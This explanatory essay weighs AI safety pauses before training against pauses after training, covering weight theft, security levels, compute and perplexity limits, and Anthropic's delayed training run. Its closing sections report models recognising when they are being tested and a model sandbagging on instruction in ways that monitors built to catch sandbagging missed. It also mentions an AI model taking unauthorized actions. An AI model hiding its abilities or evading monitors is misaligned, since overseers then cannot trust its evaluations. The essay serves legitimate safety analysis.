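# Pausing before or after a dangerous frontier model is trained

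## The two kinds of pause and what there is to steal

A safety pause is an AI developer's decision to stop building or using a model because of the harm it might do. The issue arises mostly with frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their day. A developer can pause at several points, and for security the main difference between them is whether the dangerous model exists yet. A *pause before training* takes effect before anyone has created a model with the feared capability. A *pause after training* is based on evidence about a model that already exists, with its weights in storage or in use. Weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and anyone who copies them and has suitable hardware can run the model.

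Suppose two companies both expect their next model to be good enough at biology to help an amateur build a weapon. One cancels the training run. The other trains the model, confirms through testing that it is that capable, and neither releases it nor lets staff use it. The two decisions look much alike from outside because nobody gets to use the model in either case. But the second company now has files that a foreign intelligence service would very much want, and it must guard them for as long as it keeps them.

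Anthropic has already paused before training a frontier model. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company disclosed in its October 2026 stock market filing that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. It said it first wanted stronger safeguards against theft of its weights and intellectual property. Some weeks earlier, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) had reported a related move of around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams.

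### What exists after each step

Work on a frontier model starts with research. Staff try out ideas on small models, choose data, write the training code and settle the architecture, meaning the structure of the model before any training. This work produces a training recipe: the code, data choices, settings and insights needed to train a model of a given strength. A thief who gets the recipe still has to do the training, which is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research nonprofit RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

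The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns patterns from a very large body of data. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the stage that takes the most computing power. The developer saves copies of the weights during the run, called checkpoints, which matter when a run stops halfway. At the end, the developer has a base model.

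Once a model is trained, a thief can steal its weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, describes the weights as effectively a single computer file, and access to that file as equivalent to having trained the model. According to RAND, a thief with the weights needs only two more things, the computing power to run the model and its architecture. The computing power costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The architecture is easier to take than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, and an attacker might even infer it from the weights. The defender's one advantage here is that frontier weights run to terabytes, and a transfer of that size is easier to spot and block than the transfer of a short document.

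After pretraining, developers refine the base model, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. This changes the weights, and a thief who steals the new weights gets a more capable model than the base model.

Dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model could enable severe harm) add no new weights, but they produce results, along with the prompts and tools that testers used to draw out the model's best performance. These are also worth stealing, because a thief could learn from them which file to take and how to get the dangerous behaviour out of it.

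Once staff begin to use the model in their work, the same file sits on more machines, and more people and programs can reach it. Release usually means access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Customers see the outputs but never the weights, although RAND lists attacks that try to copy a model through its outputs. If the developer publishes the weights, it no longer has any reason to guard its own copy.

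A company that pauses between testing and release keeps the model from its customers and avoids attacks through the API. But it still has the file of model weights that a thief would want, just as it would after a release.

### Why training is harder to undo than use

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, criticises safety policies that concentrate on testing a model just before its release in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Crash tests before sale suit cars because the main danger is to the buyer, but a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals its developers never intended.

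In a footnote, METR compares what a developer gains by stopping at each stage. Taking a model off the public API ends the risk of misuse by outside customers, and stopping staff from using it ends the risks of that use. But once the model exists, its weights could be stolen even if nobody trains it any further. METR calls training "much less reversible" than use or release, and says the risk of theft remains "absent strong security measures".

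The developer could delete the weights after training, which would leave nothing to steal, provided that it deleted every copy and nobody had already taken one. Both conditions are hard to verify. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes to theft, and notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. A company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, and hopes to make it safe later, also has a strong reason to keep it.

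METR concedes that a developer gets some protection from hiding a model's existence or abilities. A company that keeps its model locked away can do this, at least until its staff disclose the information.

METR recommends that developers forecast what a model will be able to do, avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle, and secure their existing weights before they build stronger models. *Certified Safe* presents a legal version of the same idea, in which a regulator must approve a training run before it starts, partly to defend against theft by foreign states. Both positions assume that security is weak. If a company could protect its weights from everyone indefinitely, the risk of theft would give it much less reason to stop before training rather than after.

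### Five grades of protection

People usually assess that premise using the scale in RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They then defined five cumulative security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably hold off.

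| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on a low-priority job |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | Intelligence agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
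| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

The requirements rise steeply towards the bottom of the table, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and thought that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

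*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements developed with AI companies and government partners, suggests how slowly a company would be able to improve its security. Its first revision mostly covers measures that an organisation must plan years in advance, such as building facilities and buying hardware. This is a problem for a pause after training, because tests can show in an afternoon that a model is dangerous, but the company will have to store it using whatever security it decided to build years earlier.

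A model that nobody uses should be easier to protect than one that serves customers. In RAND's account, much of the difficulty comes from the need to keep models online. The SL5 benchmark calls for storing weights that are not in production use on a completely isolated network, and a company that has taken its model out of all use can do this without losing any business. How much protection this would give is unclear, because RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the upper security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

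The most ambitious claims developers now make about which attackers they can withstand stop around SL3. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers commit to security against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and others do not. Later reports put even SL3 in doubt. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story of December 2026, puts both companies at or below level 3. Based on a second account of the story, Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, that placement seems to rest on two unnamed people. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

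Anthropic more or less agrees. According to Free Press Journal, the company concedes in its August 2026 risk report that its defences fall short against sophisticated insiders and state hackers with advanced techniques, and maintains that no leading developer has reached the level of security it would need. OpenAI told the Financial Times, according to Newsit, that it gives model security high priority and has many layers of protection, but this doesn't establish which attackers those layers would stop.

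So a company that trains a dangerous model today and shelves it can expect, roughly, to keep it from criminals. It cannot expect to keep it from a determined major state. People in the field appear to share the worry. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank what most needs doing, first place for importance went to a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. (Several of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security, as they disclose.)

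### What thieves are known to have taken

However, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cites press reports about Meta's language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024, which described both as leaks, not break-ins.

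As far as anyone has said, the intrusions that came to light in 2026 did not reach weights either. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that they started with a doctored image on the company's public developer forum and reached its internal code repository in under 72 hours, for less than $3,000 in AI usage. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes the exercise as security testing. In October, another security firm, Cathedral, took less than 12 hours to reach Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salary data and internal chat messages about its most advanced models, through flaws in ordinary sales and personnel software. Anthropic says nobody reached its code or weights. The same month, the FBI arrested an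 OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a television in the executives' meeting room.

The reports give no sign that anyone tried to breach the protections around the models themselves, so these cases are weak support for Infobae's conclusion that those protections held. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, and OpenAI paid Hacktron a bounty. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI #192* that testers and well-meaning hackers carried out most of the important hacks so far, and expects this luck to run out.

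The lack of a confirmed theft is decent evidence that no criminal group has put a stolen frontier model up for sale, but it is almost no evidence that states haven't stolen one. Many national security experts told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a frontier model would have good reasons to keep quiet about it, and the company that lost it may too.

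### Why "nothing to steal" is wrong

A company that pauses before training a model still has material worth stealing. In the 2026 cases, intruders reached internal code and discussions about advanced models, and a company has plenty of both before it starts a training run. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion study from 2026, covers the most valuable part of this material, the techniques behind AI progress. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an outsider can pick up some of them from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND considers them far harder to contain than weights, which a company can at least keep in one place and secure.

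A company that cancels a training run still has its earlier models. The best of them may fall just short of the capability it fears, and a thief with time and skill may be able to close some of that gap.

If a company pauses before training a dangerous model, there is no file to steal that already contains the dangerous capability. A thief would still need the chips, data and staff to produce it. If the company trains the model and then shelves it, a thief who steals the model file needs little more than the hardware to run it.

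## Triggers that stop a run before it starts

A developer cannot test a model before training it, so a trigger, the condition that starts a pause, has to rest on what the developer already knows. It can cap the computing power a run may use, forecast the model's abilities from the performance of smaller models and stop if the forecast looks dangerous, or refuse to start until it has safeguards ready to protect and control the model.

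### Capping the compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and a developer can work it out in advance. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That would take 100,000 chips about four weeks if each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer that has promised to stay below 10²⁶ operations therefore knows before training starts that this run would break its promise.

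*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a version for governments. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into supervised data centres, and restrict research that would weaken the limit. People could keep using existing models. Barnett aims the ban at training because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train and only a few to run. If somebody did train a catastrophically dangerous model, states would have to watch even small groups of chips. The ban would be hard to enforce, but a single company can hold itself to a compute limit without these measures.

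A compute limit caps the operations used to train a model, but the danger depends on the model's abilities, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Suppose a company sets its limit at a tenth of what a dangerous model would need today. The company could build an equally dangerous model without breaking its limit after about two years at the slow rate, or in less than seven months at the fast rate.

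One remedy is to count effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for algorithmic progress. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the operations, each of its operations counts as three. But this requires measuring how much more efficient the new method is, usually by training small models with both methods and comparing how well they predict text.

### Forecasting the loss

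During pretraining, a model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 0 if it was 1. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average of these losses over text that the developers kept out of training.

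As compute grows, the loss tends to fall along a regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, partly because no one can predict text perfectly. The second term is the part of the loss that more compute can remove. It falls as a power of compute, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts it by the same fraction. Researchers find E, A and α by training a series of small models and fitting the curve to their losses.

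Suppose a company trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and they reach losses of 1.000, 0.897 and 0.815. The first tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 0.103, and the second cut it by 0.082, about 79% as much. If the law holds, each further tenfold increase will cut the loss by about 79% as much as the one before. The fitted formula is L = 0.5 + 0.5 × C^(−0.1), where L is the loss and C is the compute, so the loss would never fall below 0.5. It predicts a loss of about 0.75 for a run of 1,000 units and about 0.70 for a run of 10,000 units. If the company had promised not to train a model with a loss of 0.72 or lower, it could approve the first run and cancel the second before training either model.

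Small measurement errors can change this forecast a lot. By the formula, the loss reaches 0.70 at about 9,500 units. If the company had measured the third loss 0.005 too high, the forecast would be about 40,000 units, and the company might approve a run that goes well past its limit. If it had measured the loss 0.005 too low, the forecast would be about 4,000 units. Real forecasters fit more than three runs, which helps, but they still have to trust the curve at sizes nobody has tried. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to the word "law" for this reason in a 2024 podcast. He called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain they would (quoted in Willison, 2024).

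### How a good loss forecast can miss a skill

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave the company unsure what the model could do. The loss is an average over all the test text, and a dangerous skill may affect very little of it. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a certain kind of reasoning about chemistry. If the probability a model gives the right token in those places rises from 10% to 90%, the model has gone from useless to good at that reasoning, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.002, which is less than the measurement error in the example above.

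Long tasks add another difficulty, because steady improvement on each step can look like a sudden jump in ability on the whole task. If a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes about 60% of the time.

A developer can try to forecast the skill directly, rather than from the loss, by plotting small models' scores on a test of that skill. This works if the small models sometimes succeed. If each of them fails all 100 attempts, the developer has no trend to extrapolate, though the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. Testers can make thousands of attempts to find rare successes, or score the individual steps, but only for skills they have thought of.

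### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued on 22 November 2026 that AI developers should set limits using a model's loss. Under his proposal, companies would agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would define "well enough" by a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

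Pachocki's case rests on the idea that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training draws them out. If that is right, the loss of the base model is the number to watch. He supported this with the log-perplexity of OpenAI's own models since GPT-3.5, figures that AI companies normally keep secret. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's code.

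| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Models still to come | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | New "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

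The percentages are converted from his scores, assuming natural logarithms, and they show that text prediction improved little while the models' abilities changed greatly. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, but the important results began only when it switched to the model that scored about 0.76.

Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear at 0.68 to 0.70, and he writes that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He also expects models in that range to be more aware of when someone is testing them. Both points favour a pause before training, because a company that tests only after training will find only the dangers it looks for, and only if the model does not behave differently during testing.

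However, a company cannot measure a model's log-perplexity before training it. If the company trains the model and then finds that it has crossed the limit, the weights are already on its servers, and the pause comes after training. To stop earlier, the company would have to act on a forecast and leave a margin for error, or watch the loss during the run and halt as it nears the limit. Pachocki does not choose between these. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not set a first limit or a date.

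### Four weaknesses, and what other researchers made of them

Many researchers welcomed the figures, and thezvi collected the reactions. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". A colleague of hers, posting in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, doubted that it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Boaz Barak of OpenAI explained the worry behind the proposal, which is that clever ideas lower perplexity and models with lower perplexity are better at producing clever ideas. He does not think it wise for companies to rush through that cycle and end up with models they cannot control.

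Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses. Scores are hard to compare between companies, they do not correspond to any task people care about, they leave out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare, first because the companies can use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 bytes of code, and each has a total loss of 240. If one company's tokenizer cuts the code into 300 tokens, its model scores 0.80 per token. If the other's cuts it into 250 longer tokens, its model scores 0.96. The tokenizers alone cause that gap, which is more than twice the distance from 0.76 to 0.70. Companies could avoid it by dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, suggested this when he published a score for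 Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model, which the company had tested on OpenAI's code with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer.

thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's own record may mix two tokenizers, since the company changed to a new one with GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but allows that it is possible, and adds that OpenAI admits to having used a small amount of held-out data.

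The choice of test text is also a problem. Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. A company could therefore get around a limit measured on code by training its model on less code and more biology. The model would score worse but could still help people build weapons. A shared limit would need test text that covers the dangerous subjects, and all companies would have to keep that text out of their training data.

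Pachocki's critics are more convincing about the gap between scores and real tasks, and he partly agrees with them. He writes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said more sharply that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted it. thezvi accepts that the mathematical results came with the model at 0.76 but asks whether the lower loss caused them, since nearly everything about these models improves over time. Researchers at Google DeepMind, according to PYMNTS, hold that a low score does not prove accuracy. A model can confidently predict almost every token of a long proof, get one crucial sign wrong, and still have an excellent average.

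Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a guess based on a short record from one company. Slowing down there would be reasonable because earlier drops in the loss brought surprises, but the record gives no reason to think a model with a loss of 0.72 is safe.

It is hard to say how far apart the limits should be because the floor is unknown. If the floor is 0.50, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 removes a little under a quarter of the remaining error, but if it is 0.65, the same drop removes more than half. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. Evenly spaced limits would then allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

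Other companies have been slower than Microsoft to publish. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capability, though thezvi complains that it has not named a specific alternative measure. He also points out that Anthropic may be unable to release such figures yet, because its stock market listing means American securities law restricts what it can say until 14 December 2026. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, strongly suspects that METR saw the equivalent scores when it reviewed Anthropic's internal data, but says he has no inside information.

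### How progress gets around both limits

Progress after pretraining, the remaining weakness on Pachocki's list, is the most serious for anyone who wants to stop a dangerous model before it exists. Developers can improve a finished base model with reinforcement learning, by giving it tools, or by letting it reason longer before it answers, and they can do all of this without lowering the base model's loss. Pachocki's example is chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increased what models could do without improving their perplexity.

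A limit on loss could miss much of a developer's progress. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they are almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from work after pretraining. If OpenAI had set a limit just below GPT-4's loss in 2023, it could have built GPT-5.2 without reaching it. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, so the measure may be more informative now.

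Compute limits can miss the same gains. A company can count the operations it uses for reinforcement learning, but it cannot know in advance how many operations other people will use to run the model. Barnett warns that longer reasoning alone might make a model dangerous, in which case governments would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. A company can therefore stay under its limit, train a model that seems safe, and learn after storing the weights for a year that somebody has found a way to make the model dangerous. It would then hold the weights of a dangerous model, which it meant to avoid.

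Algorithmic progress in pretraining affects the two limits differently. In the example above, a method ten times as efficient would let a run of 1,000 units do the work of 10,000 and reach a loss of 0.70. A cap of 1,000 units would allow this run, while a loss limit of 0.72 would forbid it only if the company had updated its forecast. If the company still used the curve from its old method, it would expect a loss of 0.75, approve the run, and discover the mistake only after training the model. It would need to refit the curve for every important change of method.

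Those changes may soon come faster. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. The loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply in 2026, and he attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. But he adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

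### Anthropic waits for its safeguards

A company can avoid much of this forecasting by asking whether it is ready for a more capable model, whatever that model turns out to do. Anthropic did this in the autumn of 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. (This may be the same delay that the company had disclosed in its stock market filing in October.)

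According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models because it had raised the standard it wanted to meet first. It needed time to better protect its weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts on human values and intentions. No test result prompted the delay, and Amodei said there had been no safety or security incident and no credible concern that one had occurred.

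Mathur gives the most detail on how Anthropic is using the time. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models, and it is now moving more than 100 others. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own. It is also improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments, and checking whether major new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training.

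Anthropic might have started the run in November and done the security work alongside it, since a model early in pretraining is not worth much to a thief. But some of the safety work has to come first. The company cannot improve the pretraining data after a model has learned from it, and moving a huge training run to a more secure cluster halfway through would be awkward. Some of the people doing the safety work would also otherwise have been preparing the run.

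The condition for resuming is loose. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, Amodei wrote that the company would wait longer if its safety and security work had not come far enough by January. Press accounts of his essay mention no required security level, test or outside approval, so the company will judge for itself whether it is ready. Six weeks is long enough to repair software and restrict access, but too short to build the kind of facilities needed to protect against the most capable states. Anthropic had conceded in August that its defences were inadequate against state hackers using advanced techniques, and that is unlikely to have changed by January.

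Smaller research projects continued during the delay, according to IANS, and Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The continuing research may mean that the delay sets back the next model's abilities by less than six weeks, because a run that starts in January can use what researchers have learned since November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. However, the company also took some of its senior technical leaders away from their usual work.

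Anthropic was also holding back models it had already trained. It postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and it limited the internal use of one while testing continued. It will also try a 14-day wait before using new frontier models in research on more capable ones. Anthropic still has to guard the weights of the trained models it holds back, whereas postponing the pretraining run means it has no additional set to guard until the run begins.

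Amodei described the delays in launching models as "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what a delay costs a company in the long run.

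In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down, and he wants the law to make other companies do the same. Under the legislation he proposes, as Mathur describes it, companies would assess their alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model. Regulators could block training if the model would cross a set capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. To block a run before it began, a regulator would need to know roughly how capable the model would be, and so would depend on the same uncertain forecasts.

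## Triggers that fire on tests of a finished model

A developer that tests a model after training it can give it dangerous tasks and see how it performs, so it does not need to forecast what the model will be able to do. The test results are much better evidence than a forecast, but the developer gets them only after the weights exist.

A pause triggered by tests of a finished model has five steps. The company sets a threshold, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. It then trains a model. Testers try to draw out the most the model can do, a process called elicitation, by rephrasing prompts, adding tools, allowing more computation, and sometimes using a version of the model that has not learned to refuse. Someone then compares the results with the threshold, which takes judgement because the tests produce scores and the threshold describes harm in the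 real world. If the model has reached the threshold, or might have, the company stops the work that the threshold covers until it has safeguards in place.

### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay its work if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop this idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute. He calls the capability a tripwire. His main example is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.

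A developer whose model can do this may offer it only in ways that would stop a determined user from getting such advice. The developer may keep the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not "deploy or even store" the model.

Taken literally, this means that a company with weak security would have to delete its model as soon as the tests came back positive. Karnofsky expects that companies would need to pause earlier, when they see warning signs. He suggests a buffer, so that the promise takes effect when tests show that the tripwire is near. A company with a buffer could test its current model, find it close to the tripwire, and cancel the next one, so that tests of a finished model lead it to pause before training the model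 it fears.

The buffer is also necessary because the most informative tests are impractical. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give capable non-experts some money, basic equipment and the AI model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Volunteers could do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive, so most developers use much easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these probably cannot replace an expert adviser, but if it does well, the company can only say that it cannot rule out the danger.

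### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for several companies at once. They published it through the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It works as follows:

1. Developers, or outside testers, check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and stops publishing related research.
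3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. The companies resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme could be voluntary, with public pressure as the only enforcement. Developers could instead sign an agreement to pause, or hire the same auditor and pause whenever any client's model fails. A law could also require them to pause. Alaga and Schuett consider the idea promising but warn that it could violate antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. They leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail and how alike two models must be to count as similar. They also cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

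For competitors that have not yet trained a similar model, this would be a pause before training. Only one company would have dangerous weights to guard. This is an advantage over separate promises, under which each company might train its own dangerous model before stopping.

But the third step, warning competitors, could make theft more likely. A developer can warn them directly, through an auditor or in public. If it does so in public, every intelligence service also learns which company to target. Alaga and Schuett want the developer to strengthen its protection against theft during the pause, perhaps eventually to a military grade that could resist states. If the company starts this work only when it announces the danger, spies will know about the model before the new defences are ready. A private warning through an auditor would be safer.

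### The detection lag

Weights become dangerous when training gives the model the feared ability, even if no one has noticed. The time between the model gaining the ability and a test revealing it is the detection lag. If the company waits for the test result before ordering stronger protection, the weights have only ordinary protection during this lag and while it installs the new protection.

Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability on 3 March, late in its training, and training ends on 20 March. Testers start work on 1 April and report on 10 April that the model may have reached the threshold. The company orders more secure storage that day, and it is ready on 15 May. The detection lag is 38 days and installation takes another 35, so the dangerous model spends 73 days under ordinary security. If a thief copied the weights on 25 March, the pause and the new storage came too late, because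 encrypting the company's copy doesn't affect the stolen one.

The company could shorten the detection lag by testing during training. If it had tested a checkpoint on 10 March and had the result nine days later, the lag would have been 16 days. The weights would still have spent 51 days under ordinary security, because the installation would have taken just as long. To remove the installation delay, the company must build the secure storage in advance, and it might then have paid to protect a harmless model. Waiting is even riskier if the likely thief is a major state, since the strongest defences take years to prepare.

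If the company keeps every new model's weights in its most secure storage from the first day of training, they won't sit in weaker storage until late test results arrive. Even that storage may still not be secure enough for a model that turns out to be dangerous.

### Weak elicitation

Tests can also miss an ability altogether. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's test results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Better prompts, more training, longer attempts or different tools might bring out more abilities.

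A model's test score can understate its ability if it refuses to answer some questions. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in making biological weapons. Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Astra's real ability lies somewhere between 63% and 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the right choice for judging the danger of theft because a thief can train the model to stop refusing.

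The result of a test can also depend on how long it runs. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used, well-protected web browser, and gave it the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents, which are helper agents that work on parts of a task. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. If the experts had stopped after one day, they would have recorded a failure.

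Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which involve real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, a less alarming result than the other team's. The results may differ because the two teams chose different targets or gave Astra different amounts of help. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's tests alone, it might have put Astra in a lower risk category.

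### Saturated and leaked tests

A test becomes saturated when models score so well that it can no longer tell them apart. OpenAI retired two of its older hacking tests for this reason. ExploitBench, a newer test, has models try to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning setting, so OpenAI learned that Astra was better than the test could measure, but not by how much.

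The score may also be too high, because Astra's training data could have included descriptions of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used another it had memorized. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws. The new test is better evidence, but if a company has to write tests after training a model, the time spent writing them adds to the detection lag.

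If a model remembers the answers to leaked test questions, it may look more dangerous than it is, and the company may pause unnecessarily and lose some time. Weak elicitation can lead the company to underestimate a dangerous model and leave the weights poorly protected for as long as it keeps them. Where theft is the concern, it makes sense to set the threshold low and accept some false alarms.

### Models that recognise a test

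Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined a nearly final version of Astra for three days. In 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning identified the situation as a test, compared with 28% for the earlier GPT-5.5. At the highest setting the figure was 51%. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave outside the tests.

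These tests looked for deception and sabotage. To hide a dangerous skill, a model would have to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, it did so in ways that even monitors designed to catch sandbagging missed. OpenAI does not report that Astra sandbagged without instructions, and a model can recognise a test without cheating on it.

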